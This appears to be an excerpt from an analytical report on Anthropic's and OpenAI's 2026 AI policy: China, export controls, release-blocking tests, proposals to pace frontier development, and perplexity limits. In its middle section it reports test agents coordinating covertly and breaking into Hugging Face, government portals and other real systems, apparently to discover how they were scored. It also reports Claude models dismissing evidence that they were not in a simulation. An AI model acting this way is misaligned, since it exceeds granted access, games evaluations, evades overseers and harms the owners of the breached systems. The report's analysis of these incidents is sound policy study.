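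Anthropic also supported talks with China about AI safety. It argued that they would go best if America had a large lead, because the lead would make it easier to influence how China handles safety. The presidential summit in Beijing that month gave this argument some support. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the idea of a dialogue on frontier AI came up there mainly because of Mythos, an American model.

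A lead may bring a rival into negotiations without making it willing to sign an agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of them. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. A country that is two years behind may suspect that any limit is meant to keep it behind. Anthropic did not say what the United States should offer China to overcome that suspicion.

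### Three requests and no slowdown

The first of Anthropic's three requests to the government was to close the loopholes in the chip controls. Prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cited, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. This got round the controls because American export law covered the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. Anthropic also wanted tighter limits on chipmaking equipment.

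Second, Anthropic asked for action against distillation, which OpenAI had complained about in February. It proposed that Congress make clear that these "attacks" are illegal, and that labs be able to share information about them with one another and the government. It added that tighter chip controls would also help, because copying a frontier model well still takes a minimum amount of compute.

Finally, Anthropic wanted the Trump administration to keep promoting exports of American AI, so that Chinese companies would have fewer places to sell theirs. In January, Amodei had mocked "spreading our tech stack around the world" as an excuse for selling chips to China. The two positions are compatible if the exports don't go to China, but Anthropic was now closer to OpenAI's case for democratic AI than it had been in 2025.

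None of these requests would slow down an American lab. Anthropic proposed no point at which American labs should pause and no tests they would have to pass. It also wanted democracies to adopt AI faster.

If a close race is bad for safety, a long lead should be good for it, but only if somebody uses the extra time. The May paper does not commit Anthropic, any other lab or the government to doing so. It comes closest in its first scenario, where a long lead gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for frontier AI. In Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony, "breathing room" meant time to hold American companies to strict rules. In 2026, Anthropic did not say what the rules should require or whether they would slow the labs down.

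The paper's numbers make this omission more serious. The low end of Anthropic's target is a 12-month lead, and the six months of safety work that Amodei had suggested to Schneider would use up half of it. The United States would then be six months ahead, not far from the scenario that Anthropic presented as a disaster. An official who took the paper seriously would have a strong reason never to use the lead for safety work.

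Anthropic's own safety policy requires it to use a lead in this way, but only if it leads every competitor. In the first scenario, "a small number of AI labs", all American, share the frontier, so the requirement would probably not apply.

### The power to block a release

Less than a month later, Amodei asked for a law that would bind the American labs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were unclear, but that Mythos had shown they were "clearly here". He compared powerful models to aircraft, which regulators test before allowing them to fly. Axios covered the proposal in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

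Amodei proposed requiring an independent evaluator to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release or withdraw it. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to include protections against political favouritism.

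Anthropic published a detailed framework at the same time, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarised. Its rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each company would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire a financially independent evaluator, under a system designed to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Anthropic wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict, whereas OpenAI had asked for an exemption in return for voluntary tests.

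This does limit Anthropic, and it partly answers Stewart's complaint. Amodei had said in January that stronger evidence would justify stronger rules, and within five months he decided that the evidence was strong enough. He added that AI might eventually become more like nuclear material than aircraft, and that governments might then need to go further.

His account oversimplifies the earlier years, though. He wrote that Anthropic settled on transparency because it was too early in 2023 and 2024 to design good rules. But in July 2023 he had already asked the Senate to require tests during training and before release. His June proposal concerned release and deployment, so a lab could apparently keep training a stronger model while regulators blocked its previous one. The proposal would make labs more careful about what they sell, but it might not do much to slow the development of the most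 advanced models.

### A coalition that shares chips

The last part of the June essay is about democracies leading the world in AI. Amodei wrote that a country three years behind would be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wanted democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and share AI's economic benefits.

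The plan resembles Amodei's entente strategy of 2024, which also combined incentives with pressure, but it adds a requirement that members reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, such as limits on governments' mass analysis of data they buy about their citizens. Amodei hoped that less democratic countries, and ideally the whole world, would join once they were ready to meet the coalition's standards. If some regimes stayed repressive, the coalition could "contain and outcompete" them. The Decoder called this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

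The essay therefore contained both parts of the January plan, a chip policy to gain a lead over China and a law to restrain American labs, but Amodei no longer connected them. He justified the lead by citing military and economic power and the danger of repression, and did not say again that democracies should use some of the lead for safety.

### The charge that Anthropic merged two claims

The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic often combines the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety rules with a different claim, that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second, as Tegmark did when he proposed that both countries adopt safety standards.

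According to the Review, combining them may make everyone less safe. The more Anthropic warns that AI could be catastrophic, the stronger the American case for keeping chips from China. But Chinese officials then have more reason to see American labs as part of a military project, and to treat safety standards as a way of holding China back. Both governments may respond by tightening control of their labs. The Review also cites reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing. The Review proposes that the United States lead a framework that includes China and deals with narrow problems, such as reporting accidents and giving notice before releasing dangerous models.

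Anthropic can answer that it gave a reason for connecting the claims, since it thinks a close race would make both companies and governments less careful. Amodei had also admitted in January that safety and speed conflict, so he had not simply confused them. This is a good defence of the January essay, where the lead was meant to allow more careful work. It is a weaker defence of the May paper, which sets out a plan to confine Chinese AI companies to a few autocratic customers but contains no promise that American labs would be more careful in return.

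### Rules for outsiders

The Toda Institute published a different objection three days after the June essay. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, welcomed Amodei's call for binding tests but thought the international half of his plan did not match the dangers he described. A virus designed with AI would infect people inside and outside the coalition. To prevent this, inspectors need access to wherever the danger is, which may be in countries the coalition does not trust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

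Ryan noted that Amodei compared AI to nuclear weapons but ignored how countries had responded to those weapons. Countries had formed alliances, but they had also created the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections that covered rivals as well as friends. He also objected that the essay mentioned developing countries only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak health systems and poor defences against hackers. He wanted the United Nations to start working on ways to check compliance before the next big advance. He admitted that this would be hard, since the United States had rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001 after years of negotiation.

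The best reply is that a coalition could start sooner and would cover the most dangerous models first. If every frontier lab is American, as in Anthropic's first scenario, rules for American labs apply to new dangers as soon as they appear. But China would reach the same abilities 12 to 24 months later, by Anthropic's estimate, and the coalition's inspectors would have no access there. A coalition could therefore allow time to negotiate wider rules, but those rules would still be needed.

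In January, Amodei thought a global agreement on biological weapons might work, because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". That would have been a good first item for talks between the coalition and China, but he did not include it in the June plan.

### Who gains from the June proposals

In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui read the June essay as a statement of Anthropic's interests. They argue that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that warning about danger advertised its skill at managing it. Anthropic already paid for extensive safety testing, they say, so a law requiring tests would cost it little while burdening start-ups, universities and open-source developers.

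The last point mostly fails because of the thresholds in Anthropic's framework. A university or a young company does not earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion researching it. The rules would apply to Anthropic and its largest competitors, though they might still favour whichever company had the best testing. Anthropic did stand to benefit from looking responsible, as this reading holds, but that is no reason to think the tests are a bad idea.

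Yao and Guo also thought Amodei was trying to repair his relationship with the Trump administration. They noticed that he wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, which would leave foreigners unprotected. The criticism is fair, and it also applies to the surveillance limit Amodei had defended against the Pentagon. He did propose that autonomous weapons everywhere be accountable to courts and legislatures, but these would be the courts and legislatures of the country using the weapons.

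Proposing mandatory testing, however, was an unlikely way to please the administration. The president's recent executive order had rejected licensing and set up a voluntary arrangement for labs to give the government early access to their models. Amodei called the order a step in the right direction and asked the government to go further.

On 12 June, two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Yao and Guo concluded from this that a lab that ties itself to national strategy may be harmed by doing so.

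Anthropic objected that the government was worried about a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that other companies' models could already do the same things. That may have been true, but Anthropic had rejected this kind of excuse in 2023. Still, the episode supports Amodei's proposal more than it undermines it. He had asked for a power that depended on independent tests and had protections against arbitrary use. According to The Cairo Review, the government gave Anthropic no evidence or specifics, and officials appeared to be improvising.

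### Reasons and limits across the three documents

In January, Amodei justified speed mainly by arguing that others, including autocracies, would build powerful AI anyway. In May, Anthropic based its case for extending the American lead on the danger of Chinese power, and Amodei made a similar argument in June.

In January, Anthropic cited the dangers of AI itself to argue for a little restraint, and in June to argue for a power to block releases. In the May paper, it cited these dangers mainly as a reason to stay ahead of China, whose labs it considered less careful than American ones.

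Amodei's January essay was the only one of these to say that democracies should use their lead to build AI more carefully. In May, Anthropic wanted the lead for security, markets, influence over the world's rules, and leverage in talks with Beijing. In June, Amodei wanted it for defence and for containing repressive governments.

Anthropic supported disclosure laws in January and asked for no new limits on American labs in May. In June it asked for mandatory tests that could keep its own products off the market, which was the strongest limit it had requested since Amodei's Senate testimony.

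The January essay extended the safety-first rationale, although it allowed for only a slight slowdown. In the May paper, Anthropic replaced that rationale by using safety as an argument for getting ahead, and it asked nothing of the labs that would benefit. In his June essay, Amodei again called for restraint by law, but he still had no plan for using the lead to slow down.

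## The proposals of late 2026 to slow frontier AI

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on training research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, traces the week's public argument to Coxon's post. On 12 September, Amodei called on every frontier lab, including his own, to slow down, three months after he had asked for a law to block dangerous models.

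In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed "pacing" AI, which he distinguished from halting it. Labs would keep training new models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The phrase came from an earlier open letter by AI workers. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project defined pacing more strictly, as moderating when anyone in a given country develops AI above a set level of capability. Pacing in that sense has to change when such AI is developed, whereas a lab could meet Amodei's definition by doing its safety work thoroughly and quickly, without delaying anything.

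### The two events that changed Amodei's mind

Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, each stronger model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner. Safety work that depends on people studying the results does not speed up to match. Amodei thought the process could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the models, and that labs should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, notes that most recent outside assessments could not rule out such a drastic acceleration within one to two years.

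In January 2025, Amodei hoped that using AI systems to help build smarter ones would turn a temporary American lead into a durable advantage, but by September 2026 this same process was his first reason for slowing down.

His second reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents when they broke into the platform, which nobody had asked them to attack. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another had been communicating on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

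Amodei called the swarm a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The attack hurt nobody and cost little. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the whole internet by hijacking computers and keeping control of them, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His worry was not based on a calculation, and controlling the internet is much harder than breaking into one company.

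*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other attacks by OpenAI's agents that summer. The agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, and they discounted the evidence that they were not.

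In 2025 Amodei had told Jordan Schneider that people who wanted a pause should produce convincing evidence of danger. American labs later produced some of that evidence by accident, which weakens the argument Anthropic had made in May that carelessness was mainly a reason to keep Chinese labs behind.

### Evaluators, democracies and China

In the first of Amodei's three steps, each lab would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same access as employees. The team would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He put this step first because competitors have little reason to trust a lab's promise to slow down if they cannot tell whether the lab is keeping it.

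Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. It promised to let outsiders watch but made no promise about speed. It had withdrawn its earlier promise about speed in February, when it loosened its training pledge.

The second step was for labs in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. This step fills the largest gap in his 2024 entente strategy, which gave American labs no way to slow down together.

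In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. He believed that if slowing down gained even one or two extra years before models reached critical levels of capability, labs could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

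Amodei's proposal fits Anthropic's original safety-first rationale better than it might seem. In 2023 the company argued that researchers had to study models close to the dangerous ones. Somebody who believes that should want to reach such models and then go slowly, as Amodei proposed. The proposal depends on the labs recognising when to slow down, and Coxon, who had worked at two of them, plainly doubted that they could.

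### A slowdown no longer than the lead

According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei also wrote that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that democracies' labs have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American labs slowed down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American labs were trying to prevent or, if they avoided those risks, could dominate democracies militarily.

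In his interview with Schneider and his January essay, Amodei had treated the American lead as a safety margin. In his slowdown plan, it became the upper limit on any slowdown, and the rest of his China policy was meant to widen it. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, to stop smugglers, and to keep Chinese users from accessing foreign data centres remotely. He also wanted action against distillation and better security at the labs. He thought these measures could widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to a passage quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

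If the lead is six months, Amodei's rule allows a delay of at most six months, which is between a quarter and a half of the time he wanted. Export controls could make up the difference, but that would take three to five years, and he feared a dangerous swarm within one. Some of his measures would work faster. A lab can improve its security in months, and Chinese developers who learn by copying American models would slow down a little when the Americans did. Even so, for the period that worried him most, the plan relies heavily on its third step, an understanding with China, whose progress the rest of the plan is meant to hold back.

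### Beijing's answer

On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that only looked like a statement about safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*).

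Global Times also interviewed three Chinese specialists. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's free, open models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology supposedly decides the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises the company's value.

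State newspapers choose which experts they quote, but Western critics share Xiang's complaint. The two requests don't strictly contradict each other, since rivals do sometimes agree to limits, but it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept them together. Beijing would be agreeing to slow down under a plan whose author had publicly said he wanted China to end up further behind.

Some outlets made China's reaction look harsher than it was. Stan presented a Commerce Ministry statement about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry made the statement on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, and that it concerned American accusations of distillation. The ministry threatened countermeasures, but it also said that the two presidents had agreed that their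 governments would hold talks on AI and that China was willing to have "constructive and professional discussions".

Castillo and Chan add that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called, in an article, for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The article is not a commitment, and the ministry may have been thinking mainly of threats to the Party. But it is some evidence that people in China are concerned about losing control of AI, and Shultz accuses Amodei of assuming without evidence that they are not. In a television interview after the essay, Amodei went only as far as saying that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI for bioterrorism.

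### Trump's answer, the accord and the hotline

Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. But the day after it appeared, President Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Castillo and Chan.

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with the president. Amodei's cap was supposed to prevent a gift to China, because American labs would never slow down by more than their lead. But they could still use up the whole lead. That would be acceptable to people who wanted the lead in order to make AI safer, but not to people who wanted it for military superiority, which was the reason the labs had mostly given Washington for two years.

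On 29 September Trump gathered the heads of the industry at the White House, where he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on what he had renamed "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* counts four layers of oversight, some external, and reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

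Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported that Trump also backed more data centres. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. So the administration accepted the checking part of his first step while promising more of the growth he wanted to slow.

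The third step began modestly around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in late September, when the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) applauds the agreement in a footnote.

A hotline is useful when AI agents can escape from a laboratory and get into computers in other countries, as OpenAI's did in Australia. If American agents broke into a Chinese ministry's computers, officials in Beijing would see an attack from the United States, and Washington would need a quick and credible way to tell them it was an accident. The Cairo Review had suggested accident reporting as one of the narrow problems the two countries could start with. But a hotline does not require either country to train its models more slowly.

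### Whether Anthropic would gain

Other critics thought the plan served Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, had been profitable for two quarters in a row, and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic, in a post that Global Times quoted, citing the BBC.

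These critics can cite Amodei's promise in the essay that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every lab slows down equally, the leading lab stays ahead. A start-up with a better idea might reasonably object to an agreement among the leaders on how fast anyone may go.

That is a reason to worry about who makes the rules, which was Karpf's main question. He did not want the industry to regulate itself. His objection applies more strongly to the White House accord, under which the companies promised to supervise themselves, than to Amodei's proposal, whose second and third steps need governments. Anthropic also has mixed interests in a slowdown, because a lab that expects to extend its lead loses something by agreeing to hold its position.

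### Forethought's case that the United States can afford it

Trump and Leavy assumed that the United States would lose its advantage over China if it slowed down. In October Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, took the safety case for granted and tested their assumption about China. Parrack defined pacing as running AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute labs use for it, while continuing to put AI to use.

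Parrack argued that people should measure the American lead in compute rather than in research. American labs are only a few months ahead in research, but the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, an advantage that Parrack expected would take years to erase. A cap on research would leave all of the American chips in place.

More compute means faster research, because a lab can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. The gain is less than proportional, since many experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimated that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that at equal capability this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. Those figures imply that speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. On that assumption, an American lab would face these choices:

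| Compute spent on research (Chinese lab = 1) | Research speed (Chinese lab = 1) | Share of the lab's compute left for safety and other work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.9 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 43% |
| 1 | 1 | 71% |

In the last row, the American lab does research at about half its possible speed, so a year's worth of progress takes about 22 months. It still keeps pace with its Chinese rival, so its lead stays the same. This is a better offer than Amodei's, because a country with far more chips can slow down considerably without losing any of its lead, while Amodei assumed that a slowdown would reduce it. The middle row, which Parrack suggested as one option, would even let the lead grow, but gains only about four months for each year of progress.

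The weak point is the assumed research speed. If American labs really did research nearly twice as fast, their lead should already have been growing, but it has stayed at a matter of months. Perhaps the advantage is only now appearing, as AI does more of the research, or perhaps Chinese labs get much of their progress by copying, which a table about research speed omits. Parrack acknowledged copying, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could steal or distil its way to the frontier overnight. This was another argument for pacing, because labs are not on course to protect themselves against a foreign state and need time to do so.

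Parrack's other arguments depend less on research speed. A lab that paced itself might lose no time overall if it avoided setbacks, just as runners who pace themselves often finish sooner. OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. One pause, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

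The United States could also still use its compute to run AI. Even if China's models were as good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers and put several AI defenders against every AI attacker. Parrack added that if China spent half its compute on research and an American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else. If China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, China would have half a unit left and the United States eight and a half. However, this calculation includes only one American lab. If four labs each spent half a unit, the United States would still have 14 times as much left as China.

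The first of three objections Parrack considered is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. By Parrack's national figures, the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, so an American lab would need a little over a ninth of US compute to exceed China's entire supply. A lab with a quarter of US compute would have more than twice as much as a pooled Chinese project, though this is a smaller lead than the national one.

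The second objection, that export controls might fail, is more serious. If America's compute advantage over China fell to two to one, a lab with a quarter of American compute would have half as much as China could pool. The argument that the US could slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on keeping chips from China, and Amodei had linked a slowdown to export controls for the same reason.

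The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, because labs do not release all their best models and a Chinese lab could be further along than it appeared. Spare chips would let American labs speed up again once they noticed. Whether they could catch up would depend on how fast the Chinese models were improving themselves by then, and that process is poorly understood.

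### Part 2 and Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *Part 2*. Labs would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, much as he had asked in June and September. The law would also set a speed limit to keep AI from improving itself without human guidance, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. It would therefore affect how fast labs develop their models as well as what they may release.

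He also wanted Congress to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both proposals. OpenAI had requested nearly the opposite in March 2025, arguing that it needed relief from state laws and protection from liability because China was catching up.

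Anthropic took two steps of its own. Under one, it would wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research to make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company called this rule experimental.

A fixed two-week wait matters more as development speeds up. A lab that took 60 days to get from one model to the next would now take 74, nearly a quarter longer. If AI cut those 60 days to seven, the wait would triple the total to 21. A lab that always waited could not go through more than about 26 generations a year, however good the models became. A legal version would need a good definition of a model that advances the frontier, because a lab might otherwise make many small improvements that never counted as one.

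The other step was that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, says that pretraining moved from November to January. Lotz reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary.

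In 2022 Anthropic held back a finished model, the first Claude, but could still work on the next. Delaying training is a bigger sacrifice, and the company announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when most chief executives would prefer to talk about growth. Embedded evaluators could tell whether the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November, which outsiders cannot easily do.

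Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the competitors he had in mind were American. Nobody suggested that six weeks would let China take the lead. Part of the delay went into protecting the weights from theft, which anyone worried about China should welcome.

China remained part of Amodei's argument. He gave three reasons why stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", the benefits were great, and he believed that people could build AI safely. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He also supported keeping the export controls and, as Mowshowitz notes, three chip bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He argued that the United States had other ways to restrain China and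 enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Mowshowitz agreed with all of this about China but was more critical of the idea behind Anthropic. Amodei calls that idea a "race to the top", in which a careful lab shows that good practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Amodei conceded that this works better if the careful lab is in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety that he considers "woefully inadequate". Amodei's concession reflects a long-standing weakness of the safety-first rationale, which holds only if a careful lab's contribution to safety outweighs the speed it adds to the field. Amodei cited Anthropic's record as evidence that it does, but nobody has measured the two effects.

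### OpenAI's limit and how to measure it

On the same day as *Part 2*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

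OpenAI had made a similar suggestion in February 2023, that the leading labs might one day agree to limit the growth of compute. Altman and Brockman wanted a limit based on what a model can do rather than on the compute that goes into it. A lab with better methods can get more out of the same chips, which a cap on compute doesn't account for.

They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to the words that came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Measuring it takes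 little computing power, requires no experts to mark answers, and works even on a model whose skills nobody has thought to test.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

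The last point is the most worrying, because pretraining mainly improves a model's predictions of text, while reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on tasks, can make it a much better programmer or hacker without improving those predictions at all. A lab that reached the limit would therefore shift its compute to reinforcement learning, where progress would not count toward the limit. Training that rewards high scores may also teach models to treat scores as a goal, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. Perplexity also has no obvious human level, since somebody who writes excellent English may be poor at guessing the next word of a stranger's email. An agreement to stay within some distance of human ability would need one or more other measures.

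OpenAI was still arguing for democratic AI in June 2026, four months after it complained to Congress about DeepSeek. In September, Altman endorsed an essay in which the lead over China set the limit on any slowdown.

The November proposal is hard to reconcile with this. In 2024 Altman had written that either democracies or authoritarian states would shape AI, with "no third option". Never building superintelligence is a third option, and he now preferred it to losing human control. In 2025 OpenAI had told the White House that a narrow lead leaves no room for extra rules. If only American labs accept the limits, OpenAI has to explain why that reasoning no longer applies. If Chinese labs are to accept them too, it will need an agreement with companies it has spent the year accusing of theft.

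### Where the two arguments meet and where they collide

Until 2026 the labs mostly made the safety argument and the China argument to different audiences. Amodei's pacing essays combined them into one plan, in which the labs need time for safety work but have only as long as their lead over China lasts.

With a six-month lead over China, a lab can spend four months fixing a safety problem and stay ahead. If the fix takes a year, it can't do both, and the essays differ on what should happen then. In September, Amodei said that slowing down by more than the lead would create a significant risk to national security. In November, he said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. It is more likely that the labs could make AI safe but would need longer than their lead allows. The United States would then have to gain the extra time by restraining China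 or reaching an agreement with it.

Those two methods conflict. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 model, the winner's safety level depends on its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. Export controls widen the lead, but an essay that openly aims to widen it probably also increases the enmity, as Beijing's reaction suggests. Parrack argues that a large advantage in compute would let American labs slow down without falling behind. This argument reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because the advantage depends on the same export controls.

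Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but saw a contradiction in Amodei's argument. Amodei fears a Chinese lead because AI might outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes countries powerful. Bauschard asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. Amodei's answer would be that control depends on how carefully people build it, which is why he wants the extra time. That answer is consistent, but it makes the China argument depend on the safety argument, because an American lead is worth having only if Americans can control what they build with it.

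Trump's reaction, "Whoever wins AI, wins," was a fair summary of what OpenAI had told his administration, and of much of what Anthropic had told it. In practice, an official can accept that argument without considering the second half of the case, which is about using the lead to slow down.

### The four questions at the end of 2026

Amodei still wants to build AI partly to keep authoritarian states from building it first. This is no longer a reason to go as fast as possible, and he called building too fast "reckless". Parrack's work suggests that the United States could stay ahead of China at well below full speed, if its advantage in chips is as large and useful as it seems.

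The dangers of AI itself are now both companies' main reason for restraint. Their proposals centre on loss of control, which OpenAI had left out of its Economic Blueprint and Anthropic had barely mentioned in its 2025 submission to the White House.

In September, Amodei wanted a lead over China so that labs would have time for safety work, and for the first time he limited that time to the length of the lead. He still wanted the lead for military security too, but any months used for safety work would reduce it. OpenAI has been less clear about how its proposed limits would fit with its aim of keeping America ahead.

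To limit itself, Anthropic let in outside evaluators, delayed a model by at least six weeks, and asked Congress for a law that would slow both it and its competitors. These steps are small compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted, and Anthropic can reverse the voluntary ones. OpenAI offered to accept a limit if other labs agree, but the limit would use a measure that Anthropic thinks would not work.

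The September essay and *Part 2* extend the safety-first rationale more fully than anything else Amodei had written since 2023, because they tie a slowdown to the lead instead of leaving it for later. OpenAI's proposal brings back a part of the company's rationale that had been missing from its appeals to Washington since 2024. OpenAI has not yet told Washington which argument should take priority when the lead is short.

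## Whether China is racing, and how large the American lead is

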